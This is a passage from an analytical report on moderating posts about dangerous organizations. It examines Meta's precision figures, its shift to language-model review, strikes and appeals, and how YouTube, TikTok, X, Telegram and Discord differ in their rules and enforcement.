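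People don't always agree on whether a post glorifies a dangerous organization. The Oversight Board could not agree whether the "Slavic Army" picture was glorification, an unclear reference or neither. If specialists give the same post three different labels, engineers have no correct label to train the software on.

### An audit of hate speech on Twitter

Research on hate speech, a related problem, shows the trade-off between precision and recall on real posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on a single day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Trained native speakers labelled each tweet three times. On average across languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

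Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed them only slightly more often than other tweets, but it was much more likely to remove scams and adult content.

The researchers then tested whether software could do better. They tried several classifiers and used the best one for each language, but no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. They also tested GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, without giving it labelled examples. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. Results were especially poor for non-European languages. Many false alarms were insults that did not target a protected group. Others were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, much as a newspaper quotes a Taliban spokesman.

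The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Going by these averages, roughly one tweet in 22 in that group was hateful, so software that deleted the whole group would be wrong about the other 21. A reviewer who started there would still find hateful tweets about fifteen times as often as one who read tweets at random.

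Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, in which moderators first read the tweets that were likely to be hateful and already attracting attention. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, the system would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the exposure in German, while doing the same in Arabic would take at least ten times as many. They estimated that Twitter could have prevented 80% of the exposure in English for about 1.3% of its annual revenue. They concluded that so much hate stayed up because of how Twitter spent its money, and that the technology was good enough to assist moderators but not to replace them.

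These percentages probably don't apply to Meta's rule on dangerous organizations. Software can start by searching for a listed group's name, while hate speech often has no equivalent, and matching already finds copies of known propaganda. Meta can also train models on its own reviewers' decisions, while the audit used publicly available tools, and newer language models than GPT-5.1 may do better. But applying Meta's rule also requires determining which tier a group belongs to and whether a post counts as neutral discussion, which a hate speech classifier doesn't have to do. Mistakes about quotations are the most likely to occur under Meta's rule too, because a post that quotes a banned opinion contains the same words as a post that expresses it.

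### Meta's figures for terrorism and hate groups

Outsiders depend on what Meta chooses to measure on Facebook and Instagram. The chapter on terrorism and organized hate in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers the prevalence of violations, the amount of content Meta acted on, the share of that content Meta found before users reported it, appeals, and restored posts. It leaves out criminal organizations and mass murderers, so it can't be used to check how Meta handles posts about the Sinaloa Cartel, for example. The chapter still describes the ban as covering content that "praises, supports or represents" these groups, although Meta removed the word "praise" from the rule in December 2023.

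None of these measures is precision or recall. Restored posts are a poor measure of wrongful removals because many users never appeal, and Meta does not allow appeals where it sees "extreme safety concerns". Meta also restores some posts because circumstances have changed, not because the removal was a mistake.

The share of content that Meta found before anyone reported it leaves out whatever Meta missed, which may be a lot. Leaked documents cited by Tonneau and colleagues indicate that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

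Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct, in late 2025. In the third quarter of that year, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta counted over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram, Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

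These percentages combine all of Meta's policies, so removals under a policy that accounts for few of them could be much less accurate without changing the percentages much. To use invented figures, if removals for dangerous organizations made up 2% of the total and only 40% of them were correct, Meta would still report 91% overall as long as 92% of its other removals were correct.

Meta also emphasizes that it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Most posts are family photographs and other things no rule could plausibly cover. A reporter in Kabul needs to know what share of posts about the Taliban Meta wrongly removes, which could be many times higher.

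Meta claimed in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% by mid-2025. A platform can reduce mistakes by removing less, so judging this figure also requires a measure of missed violations. Meta reasonably answers that the prevalence of violating content has stayed about the same in most areas. But it now uses AI to help estimate prevalence as well as to enforce its rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If similar models do both jobs, a kind of propaganda that the enforcement model fails to recognize may also be missing from the prevalence estimate.

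### Facebook groups suspended in June 2025

In June 2025 Facebook suspended many groups whose members could not see what they had done wrong. These groups included ones for parents, pet owners, bargain hunters, Pokémon players and mechanical keyboard collectors, some with hundreds of thousands of members or more. Social Media Today, citing TechCrunch, reported that thousands of groups were suspended.

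Facebook accused many of the groups it had suspended of violations such as terrorism or nudity, according to OECD's *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide*, an AI-generated summary of press reports. Facebook told many administrators to expect their groups back within 48 hours. Meta told Social Media Today that it had resolved a "technical error" affecting some groups. Users inferred that faulty AI was responsible, as the summary's title states, but Meta neither confirmed this nor said what the error was.

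A classifier could have caused the suspensions, for example after a faulty update, but a bad entry in a matching bank or a bug that applied penalties to the wrong groups could have too. The difficulty of telling news from praise seems an unlikely cause, because groups about keyboards have little reason to mention terrorists. A stricter threshold might not have helped, since a broken system can assign a very high score to a harmless group.

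Something similar may have happened later that year. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in the fourth quarter of 2025. It did not name the policies involved or estimate how many users the bug affected.

### The move to language models

An ordinary classifier needs new labelled examples whenever Meta changes a definition. Engineers can instead give a language model the new rule and ask whether a post breaks it. In principle, the model could apply the distinction between praise and glorification on the day Meta changed the policy. It could also read a newspaper's caption, article and picture together and identify the exception that applies.

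WYSU (2025) reported that Meta was relying more on AI to enforce its rules by May 2025. In December 2025, Meta announced that language models had performed better than both its existing software and its human reviewers in a test on accounts impersonating celebrities. It planned to move to such models over the next few years and let people concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult decisions.

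In March 2026, Meta reported that one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and a third reduced user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80% (Meta, 2026). Meta mentioned terrorism among the severe violations that its automated searches focus on, but gave no test results for it.

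Scams and impersonation are easier to check than glorification. If an account pretends to be a singer, the real singer can say so. There is no comparable way to check whether a tribute to a dead commander celebrates his violence, so Meta first has to decide whose judgement counts as correct. Meta compares each new model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires the model to meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", but does not say what they are.

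The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models were already doing about half of the review work that people used to do. Meta wanted to raise this to 90% by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Despite the headline, these figures measure review tasks rather than staff. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the target of over 90% applies only to some types of content. Neither account indicates whether those types include posts about dangerous organizations.

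The Financial Times expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited better quality. Some employees thought the company was moving too fast and complained that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

Heise also reported that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. These may be better examples than first decisions, because somebody looked at the post a second time. But they leave out users who never appealed, and some are wrong, as the decision on the Urdu newspaper's appeal was. Meta had used Google's Gemini for this work and was telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta would have to repeat its checks after the switch, because the two models may perform differently.

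### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who described the new system as a mess. They said the models often misunderstood context, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, while Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) says a half or a third of the staff remained. One employee told the Guardian they had tried to contact certain teams and found that those teams no longer existed.

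The employees spoke anonymously, gave no error rates, and have a reason to distrust the models replacing their colleagues. But they also see wrongful removals that outsiders don't. Their complaint about other languages is consistent with the results for GPT-5.1 on Twitter but conflicts with Meta's claim that the new models understand regional slang and cultural nuance.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It had given the same two figures in June, according to The Decoder. Either the results had not changed during five months of wider use, or Meta was still quoting the old ones. Infobae says that the reports it consulted did not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody has independently checked the results.

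Taken at face value, the improvement is modest. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If a mistake means a wrongful removal, the models would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 by mistake, raising precision from 90% to about 92%.

The average could also hide worse performance in one area. If a tenth of reviewers' mistakes concerned dangerous organizations, and the models made 50% more mistakes there but 20% fewer everywhere else, Meta could still report 13% fewer mistakes overall. Meta's published results don't show whether anything like this has happened.

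Wrongful removals could increase even if the models are more accurate than people. As the employees pointed out, software works much faster than a reviewer, so each fault affects more users. Human reviewers also make different mistakes, which gives a second reviewer a chance to correct the first. If Meta used the same model to check an appeal, the model would probably repeat its mistake.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. This is weak evidence of a growing problem. Infobae cautions that the count includes only cases the group could document, and that it doesn't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. The number could also have grown partly because more people had heard of the group.

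### Where language models could help

The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* identifies potential benefits in Meta's plan, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages that Meta has neglected. It also calls for more data, publication of the results and independent oversight during the change.

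Several errors in this policy's history came from a shortage of reviewers, and language models might have prevented them. Meta had too few Urdu-speaking reviewers to check the newspaper's post for a likely mistake, and the appeal over "Ooh" went to someone who could not read Arabic. A model that reads both languages well could have checked each post within minutes, even if it only sent the doubtful ones to a person.

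Other removals followed the rules, and a more accurate model would repeat them. It could correctly identify that a patient likes the River Brigade's clinic and still remove her post as an unclear reference, because the policy permits it.

Language models could at least make the errors easier to count. Unlike a busy reviewer, a model can record in a fraction of a second which exception it applied. Meta could then have people who know the region check a random sample of these decisions, including posts the model left up, and publish precision and recall for this policy in Urdu, Arabic and English.

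## Penalties, human review and appeals

Whether software or a person removes a post, Meta notifies the user and may add a strike to the account. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, strikes for most violations lead to these penalties on Facebook:

| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | A warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for one day |
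| 8 | No posting or commenting for three days |
| 9 | No posting or commenting for seven days |
| 10 or more | No posting or commenting for 30 days |

Meta counts the dangerous organizations policy among its more severe ones. A user who breaks it may also lose the ability to advertise or livestream, starting with the first strike and for longer periods.

A user who keeps breaking the rules eventually loses the account. Meta has separate thresholds for standard and severe strikes, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), but Meta's page on restrictions gives neither number. Strikes expire after a year. For most violations, Meta adds no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, but for more severe ones the limit is four years. If the longer limit applies to the dangerous organizations policy, a user could get a strike in 2026 for a post from 2023.

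Meta made its standard penalties more lenient in February 2023. Until then, a second strike blocked users from posting for a day, and a fifth blocked them for 30 days. Meta kept immediate penalties for severe violations, including promoting dangerous organizations, so people accused of praising a listed group gained less from the reform than most users. In 2026 the Board found that another of Meta's pages still mentioned a 30-day restriction after five strikes, apparently left over from the old system.

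Meta also lets some users remove a strike by completing a short lesson on its rules. Meta says over 7.1 million Facebook users were eligible in three months of 2025. But the offer covers only first-time violations that are not severe, which probably excludes most people penalized under the dangerous organizations policy.

Instagram has far fewer steps between a warning and a disabled account. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations and only stops them from livestreaming for a time. Users need more than 1,000 followers to livestream, so many would not notice this penalty.

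### Shaun King's Instagram account

In December 2023 Meta disabled the Instagram account of Shaun King, an American activist and writer with 6 million followers. In a video on a friend's account, King said Instagram had banned him for defending the human rights and dignity of Palestinians. The Daily Beast reported that a Meta spokesperson had told the New York Post the reason was "multiple instances of praise for designated entities". His Facebook profile stayed up, which suggests that Meta was penalizing him for his Instagram posts and had not listed King himself as dangerous.

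Both explanations could be true, since a post can both defend Palestinians and praise Hamas. The statements The Daily Beast quoted don't identify any of the posts or the groups King had supposedly praised, so readers can't judge for themselves.

Around that time, Meta was replacing its ban on praise with a narrower ban on glorification, so some of King's violations may have been compliments that the new definition didn't cover. Unless Meta cancels old strikes when it narrows a rule, a user can lose an account partly for posts that would now bring a lighter penalty or none.

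### Reviews that nobody has to request

Under its cross-check programme, Meta delays removing posts by certain politicians, celebrities, businesses and news outlets until somebody has reviewed them again. In a policy advisory opinion in December 2022, the Oversight Board found that a decision took more than five days on average and that the post usually stayed up in the meantime. It concluded that the programme seemed designed mainly to serve Meta's business interests.

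Cross-check can protect news reports, such as Al Jazeera's post about the al-Qassam ultimatum, but it could also leave a politician's praise of an attack online for several days, when most of its audience would see it. Extra review does more good for a news outlet that often reports on a listed group than for a celebrity who seldom mentions one.

For the queue of likely mistakes, software picks out removed posts that may have been permitted and ranks them for another review, even if the user has not appealed. The queue helps only if reviewers reach the post, and they never reached the Urdu newspaper's post. Meta says it has since invested more in another system, Dynamic Multi Review, to reduce wrongful removals, while its most specialized reviewers handle sensitive posts about subjects such as activism and journalism.

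### Appeals to Meta

Meta publishes figures on appeals under this policy for the European Union. The table covers January to June 2025 and comes from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025).

| Dangerous organizations policy, EU | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 511,211 | 395,163 |
| Share removed automatically | 71% | 44% |
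| Appeals against removal | 86,075 | 54,840 |
| Posts restored after an appeal | 35,083 | 28,663 |
| Restored posts as a share of appeals | 41% | 52% |

Appeals succeeded much less often under Meta's policies on hateful conduct (12% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram) and on violence and incitement (16% and 19%). Those policies also require Meta to interpret what users mean, so the difficulty of interpreting language can't fully explain the gap. The gap may exist because a rule triggered by a group's name catches many posts that a second reviewer can quickly recognize as harmless.

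These rates are approximate because some of the restored posts came from appeals made before January 2025. They also don't measure how many removals were wrong, since only about one user in six appealed on Facebook and one in seven on Instagram. Across both platforms, Meta restored about 7% as many posts as it removed, so roughly 7% of removals were mistakes if every unappealed removal was correct. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure would be about 45%. The true share probably lies between the two because users who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, but neither figure includes the valid appeals that Meta rejects.

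Meta decided half of all appeals on Facebook and Instagram, across all policies, within 0.9 hours. That is fast enough to restore a news report while it is still current. But some languages have few reviewers. In 2025 Meta had 635 German-speaking reviewers for content from the EU, three for Estonian and one for Maltese. Meta is now giving much of the review work to language models.

People who report a post can also appeal if Meta leaves it up. Across all policies, about 10% of these appeals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram led Meta to remove the post. A user who reports a recruiting notice therefore seems less likely to win an appeal than an author whose post Meta removed, although many of the reports may have been unfounded.

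In the same six months, users filed 3.8 million appeals against account closures on Facebook and 11.9 million on Instagram. Meta restored the account in 23% of the Facebook cases and 39% of the Instagram cases. Nearly all the closures were for problems with the account itself, and the EU reports give no separate figure for dangerous organizations. After the Trump case, the Oversight Board asked Facebook to publish the number of account restrictions and the reasons for them. Meta lists that recommendation as complete, but the EU reports still don't show how many people lost their accounts over praise or glorification.

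### Out-of-court appeals in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which is free for users and judges whether a platform followed its own rules. From April 2025 to March 2026, it reviewed 36 removals under rules on dangerous organizations and disagreed with 22 of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It also reviewed 21 decisions to leave such content up and disagreed with nine.

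These numbers combine several platforms and include only people who chose to complain, so they can't be used to estimate how often Meta makes mistakes. They do show that users who persist have a fair chance of convincing an outside reviewer. The same is true across all policies. The European Commission reported that out-of-court bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, while platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

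A user who wins an appeal at Appeals Centre Europe may not get the post back, because its decisions are not binding. Platforms often don't tell the centre whether they have followed a decision. Decisions also take 65 days on average, and by then a news report has lost most of its value.

People with disabled accounts have an even weaker remedy. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content the centre needed in fewer than 100 of them. If a platform supplies nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default, without anybody examining the evidence, but Meta can still keep the account closed.

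### The Board's first ruling on a disabled account

On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board issued its first decision on whether Meta was right to disable an account permanently. The case fell under Meta's policies on account integrity and on violence and incitement, not its policy on dangerous organizations, but the penalties the Board examined also apply to people who praise listed groups.

Two posts on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta didn't review these threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew, and it first removed only a post calling her a "whore". After a second complaint, it found the threats and disabled the account. Meta had restricted the account ten times over the previous year, seven times for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped it from livestreaming.

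The Board agreed with Meta that the threats justified closing the account but criticized the system Meta used to reach that decision. Meta can disable an account for accumulated strikes or for a single "egregious" violation, and the Board found it hard to tell from Meta's pages which violations count as egregious. It also objected that Meta had no lesser penalty for such a violation, such as a long suspension, even when there were mitigating circumstances.

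The Board suggested temporarily blocking Instagram users from posting, which would fit an offence committed in a post better than a ban on livestreaming does. This could have given Meta an alternative in King's case, though a suspension is still unjust if the posts broke no rule.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who could not appeal or didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts. Some said Meta had wrongly accused them of sharing child sexual exploitation material. SMEX (2026) argued that users should be able to appeal every penalty, and complained that Meta's page on restricting accounts did not link to the policies that users could be restricted for breaking.

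The ruling did not give these users a right to appeal to the Board, which still depends on Meta to refer cases about disabled accounts. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It instead set out principles for the whole industry, including publishing penalty thresholds, giving users detailed reasons and telling them whether a government had asked for the account to be disabled.

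### The Iron Guard profile picture

The case that the Oversight Board announced on December 2, 2026, about the Instagram account with the Iron Guard profile picture, concerns dangerous organizations as well as hateful conduct. The photograph shows Horia Sima, one of the group's leaders, saluting beside Ion Antonescu, Romania's military ruler during most of the Second World War. A banner behind them shows the face of the group's founder, Corneliu Zelea Codreanu.

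Two users reported the account for hateful conduct. A human reviewer decided that the picture broke the dangerous organizations policy, and Meta removed it, added a severe strike and disabled the account. The user did not appeal. Meta referred the case to the Board because it has difficulty judging a user's intentions from their profile. When the Board announced the case, it was inviting public comments and had not yet made a decision.

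Meta's inference is reasonable for this account, which had a racial slur in its name and no other posts. It would be much less reasonable for someone who has posted about their family for years and then changes their profile picture to honour a dead leader, such as Ismail Haniyeh. The picture may express grief, and disabling the account would also take away the user's contacts and old photographs. Meta could instead remove only the picture. The Board has asked for comments on how much context Meta should consider, so its ruling may help to distinguish these two users.

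### How penalties discourage permitted posts

Meta bases penalties on a user's number of strikes, not on the share of their posts that break the rules. Suppose a reporter writes ten permitted Facebook posts a day about the Taliban. If Meta wrongly removes three in every thousand and adds a strike each time, the reporter will have about 11 strikes after a year, enough for a 30-day ban on posting. A Taliban supporter who writes 20 forbidden posts, half of which Meta catches, will have ten strikes. The reporter can appeal, but each appeal takes time and may fail.

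The reporter could reduce the risk by writing about the Taliban less often. More careful wording would help only if the reporter knew what had caused the earlier removals, and the reporter can't learn that from a notice that names the policy but not the offending words. Severe strikes make the problem worse, because a small newspaper can lose its advertising for weeks over one mistake.

In the Urdu newspaper case, the Oversight Board cited reports that opponents of the Taliban avoided naming it. These reports are direct evidence of self-censorship, but they do not show how many people stayed silent or how much of their silence was due to strikes rather than removals. The comments on the Board's first account case are weaker evidence. They describe lost friends, customers and income, which gives other users a reason to be careful, but most commenters were not complaining about this policy.

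Penalties don't silence everyone. King said he would like to return to Instagram, but not if it meant compromising on speaking up for Palestinians. But he also had lawyers and a Facebook profile that was still active. A shopkeeper in Kabul who finds customers through her page has more to lose than he did, and less to gain, if she mentions the Taliban.

Meta could reduce this pressure without leaving more propaganda online if it removed doubtful posts but issued no strikes for them, as it already does for some symbols. The reporter would still lose about 11 posts a year but could keep working. A propagandist could exploit this by keeping every post ambiguous, so Meta might still need to penalize users whose posts are nearly all doubtful. To do so, it would have to consider the share of a user's posts that it removes as well as the number.

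## Rules on other platforms and in European law

A user whose post Meta removes can often publish the same words on another platform. YouTube, TikTok, X, Telegram and the chat service Discord all act against terrorist groups, but they differ in which groups they treat as terrorist, what they let other people say about those groups and how severely they punish violations.

### Five platforms compared

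YouTube explains its rule in its *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy*, and X does so in its *Violent and hateful entities policy* (2023). Discord's main text is its *Violent Extremism Policy Explainer*. TikTok filed its guidelines with California's attorney general as part of its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). The filed version took effect in September 2025, and TikTok announced that a new one would replace it on September 24, 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the text. Telegram deals with terrorism in a few lines of its safety overview.

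| Platform | Who counts as dangerous, and who decides | Public list of names? | What users may not post | What is allowed for news, education and art | How violations are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Violent extremist, criminal and terrorist organizations. YouTube decides, with US and UN designations among the factors. | No | Content intended to praise, promote or aid them; content they produced | Possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content and for the public interest | Software and user reports |
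| TikTok (2025 text) | Violent extremists, criminal organizations, hateful organizations, violent political organizations, and people who cause mass or serial violence. TikTok decides. | No | Praise, promotion or material support. For violent political organizations, only material support and praise or promotion of their violence | Documentary and educational content, criticism, satire, and most fiction and art | Automated checks before posting, reviewers, user reports, outside specialists |
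| X | Entities that deliberately use violence or violent rhetoric against people or essential infrastructure to further a cause, and entities that systematically promote hateful conduct. X decides. | No | Affiliating with them or promoting their activities | Discussion that is clearly educational, documentary or newsworthy | User reports are the only method in the policy |
| Telegram | No definition in the safety overview | No | Calls to violence and terrorist propaganda | No exception in the safety overview | User reports, machine learning, partner organizations |
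| Discord | Groups with a political, ideological or religious agenda that use, advocate or tolerate violence. Discord decides. | No | Organizing, promoting or supporting them, their activities or their beliefs | The ban itself contains no exception | User reports, among other methods |

Platforms publish little about how accurately they apply these rules. In the first half of 2025, TikTok removed more than 6.5 million videos for breaking its rule, 98.9% of them before anyone reported them, according to TikTok's *Combatting extremism and radicalisation* (2025). That percentage, like Meta's similar ones, does not measure accuracy.

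A California law required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as extremism, but X sued, and a federal court found those requirements unconstitutional. TikTok and X now leave the affected parts out of their filings, as X's *California Terms of Service Report* notes on its first page.

### Which rules depend on the name

TikTok's rule is the closest to Meta's. Its "violent political organizations" are non-state groups that mainly attack armies and other state targets, much like the rebel armies in Meta's Tier 2. Users may discuss these groups as long as they don't promote violence. TikTok bans all praise of groups that attack civilians, while Meta's definition of glorification no longer covers all praise. Like Meta, TikTok doesn't publish which groups belong in which category, so users have to guess.

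Users also have less information than before about which groups TikTok considers violent extremists. In the guidelines that TikTok (2024) published 16 months earlier, the category included groups designated by the United Nations, whose list is public. The 2025 definition instead refers to violence "in ways recognized as violating international norms". Governments still affect who can have an account, because TikTok's American terms of service require users to certify that they are not on any government's sanctions list.

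YouTube bans tributes to prominent terrorists if the purpose is "to encourage others to carry out acts of violence", so a tribute that only expresses grief would be allowed. But YouTube also lists celebrating terrorist leaders in songs or memorials as an example of banned content, without mentioning that purpose. Another example is songs that celebrate criminal organizations. Taken literally, it would cover many Mexican ballads about drug traffickers, unless YouTube accepts them as art.

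YouTube can remove a video made by a group on a government terrorism list because of who made it, even if it shows something harmless, such as men planting trees. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube often applies its rules on hate and graphic violence to videos by extremist groups that are not on these lists, and those rules depend on what the video contains.

X's examples concern people who act for a dangerous group by recruiting for it, distributing its propaganda or promoting violence on its behalf. This should exclude most bystanders. However, a 2024 copy of the company's *Violent Speech Policy* counted "praising Violent entities" as glorifying violence. A user who read only the policy on entities would have missed this rule.

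Discord's ban has the broadest wording, since it extends to a group's beliefs and to organizations that merely tolerate violence. Discord's separate *Violence and Graphic Content Policy Explainer* tells users not to glorify dangerous organizations and warns that Discord may act against accounts in a server (a community of chat channels) devoted to banned content. A researcher or worried parent who joins such a server without posting could therefore lose their account.

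Telegram's short text is the most conduct-based of the five. In 2015 the company said it blocked terrorist channels but would not block anyone for peacefully expressing alternative opinions (The Next Web, 2015). Its terms now forbid activities that most countries treat as illegal, according to Open Terms Archive's *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism*. This leaves it unclear whether praise is allowed, because countries disagree about whether praising terrorism is a crime.

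By September 2026, Telegram had blocked 173,437 terrorist-related groups and channels that year, about 0.7% of everything it blocked. It credits its partnership with ETIDAL, a centre in Saudi Arabia for combating extremist ideology, with removing over 200 million pieces of terrorist content since 2022. Saudi courts have convicted peaceful critics under counterterrorism law. These convictions are a good reason to want a published definition of terrorist content, though they don't prove that Telegram has removed such critics' posts.

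### A compliment about a clinic

Suppose somebody writes "The River Brigade runs the best clinics in the province" about the invented armed group from earlier. Meta could remove the post from Facebook as an unclear reference if the Brigade were in Tier 1. None of the other five companies has ruled on such a sentence, so the answers below for those companies are only inferences from the wording of their rules.

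TikTok would remove the post as praise if it classed the Brigade as a violent extremist entity. It would leave the post up if the Brigade attacked only soldiers. On YouTube, the outcome depends on which part of the policy the reviewer applies. The opening ban covers content intended to praise an organization, while the detailed items on praise mostly concern violence and the people responsible for it.

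X should probably leave the compliment up. Its policy refers at one point to promoting "illicit activities", and running a clinic is not one, though the ban itself omits "illicit". A reviewer who applied the 2024 text on violent speech could still remove the compliment as praise of a violent entity. Discord could treat it as promotion or support by reading those words only slightly more broadly than usual. Telegram has the least reason to remove it, unless it came from the Brigade's own press office.

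The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of removal. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation, and the warning expires after 90 days if the user takes a short training course. It can terminate a channel after three strikes within 90 days. X says it will "immediately and permanently suspend" any account that breaks its policy on violent entities. A doctor in the Brigade's province might be less likely to have a post removed on X than on YouTube, but could permanently lose the X account over a single mistake.

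Exceptions for educational material don't remove that risk. In 2026 TikTok took down a video in which a fact checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok cited its rule on violent and criminal behaviour, which is separate from its rule on dangerous groups but also allows educational content. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the organization's appeal.

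### Lost videos of the Syrian war

YouTube has made the same kind of mistake with material that is much harder to replace. In June 2017 Google announced that it would use more machine learning to find extremist videos. In August the New York Times reported that YouTube had removed videos and whole channels documenting the war in Syria. Some belonged to news outlets and to monitoring groups such as Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths from air strikes.

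Software could confuse the two kinds of video because activists and armed groups were filming the same war, often with the same weapons, flags and bodies in the picture. The videos differed in who filmed them and why, and residents who upload footage from a phone while under bombardment seldom explain either.

The Syrian Archive, now part of the Berlin organization Mnemonic, copies such videos so that journalists and courts can use them later. Nearly 1.75 million of the videos it had saved by June 2020 came from YouTube, and 21% of those, roughly 370,000, were no longer online, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020).

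The new software did not remove all of these videos. The count covers years of disappearances for any reason, and people also delete their own videos, sometimes because they fear for their families. But the Syrian Archive could not count videos that YouTube removed before anyone had copied them. That gap may be larger now, because today's software can delete an upload before anyone sees it.

YouTube restored some of the channels after Syrian groups and journalists complained. It told the New York Times that it sometimes removed videos by mistake and quickly reinstated them once somebody pointed out the error. This leaves it to the uploader to appeal, which an activist who has been killed or jailed, or who fled without the password, can't do. Footage from these activists is often the most important.

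YouTube has since become more forgiving towards channels, introducing the initial warning in 2019 and the training course in 2023. Under its current policy, people who post material about terrorism must include enough context in the video or audio itself, and YouTube may put an age limit or a warning screen on graphic footage instead of removing it.

The advice about context suits documentary makers better than archives. Adding narration to a clip or cutting it can make it less useful as evidence, because investigators want the original file. YouTube bans raw, unmodified copies of material made by terrorist, criminal or extremist organizations. It also bans footage that attackers film during deadly violence, but such footage is sometimes the best evidence against them. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied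 on videos of killings from social media.

YouTube could remove such videos from public view and still keep them for investigators. This would address most of the concern about propaganda, since recruiters cannot use a video that only a court can open. It would not help Syrians who wanted the world to see the bombing while it was happening.

### Listed groups' accounts on X

Some designated groups keep their accounts even while bystanders have posts removed. In February 2024 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported that X had given the check marks of its paid subscription service to accounts belonging to people and groups under US sanctions. One account was in the name of Hassan Nasrallah, then the leader of Hezbollah.

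X replied that several of the accounts in the report were not directly named on sanctions lists, and that others might display a check mark without receiving any service subject to sanctions. It said it followed its legal obligations and would take action if necessary. Some of the accounts then lost their check marks.

This reply addresses sanctions law more than X's own rules. A check mark does not prove that X received a payment, so X may be right that some of the accounts broke no law. But X also tells users that terrorist organizations have "no place" on its platform. The Tech Transparency Project found Nasrallah's account by searching for it, and X could have done the same.

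X reserves the right to make exceptions for groups that have reformed, groups engaged in a peace process, and governmental entities, including those with representatives in elected office. Hezbollah might qualify because it has members in Lebanon's parliament. If X had applied this exception, Nasrallah could have kept an account, while a foreign admirer might have lost one for promoting him. Meta, by contrast, lets users discuss listed groups that run in elections but doesn't let those groups have accounts.

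The Tech Transparency Project's report shows that some sanctioned accounts were easy to find on X. It can't show what share of them X misses, because the project searched specifically for such accounts.

Platforms sometimes leave a listed group's channel up on purpose. In October 2023 Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, argued that closing Hamas's channel might endanger lives, because Hamas had used it to warn civilians in the Israeli city of Ashkelon to leave before a missile attack. This resembles the argument for letting people share al-Qassam's ultimatum in 2021. But Hamas's channel also carried its propaganda, and a news outlet can pass on a warning without hosting the group's other messages.

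Telegram has been much stricter with Islamic State. It joined Europol, the EU's police agency, in a campaign against the group's channels in November 2019, and it publishes daily counts of the terrorist bots and channels it bans, according to GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology. Telegram seems to have made a separate decision about each of the two groups, even though its published wording is about calls to violence and propaganda.

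Enforcement on Discord and TikTok also has gaps. GNET (2026) shows a screenshot of a jihadist-related Discord server that somebody had advertised on TikTok, although both companies ban the promotion of such groups. TikTok had missed the advertisement, and Discord had missed the server it recruited people to, but one screenshot can't show how common this is.

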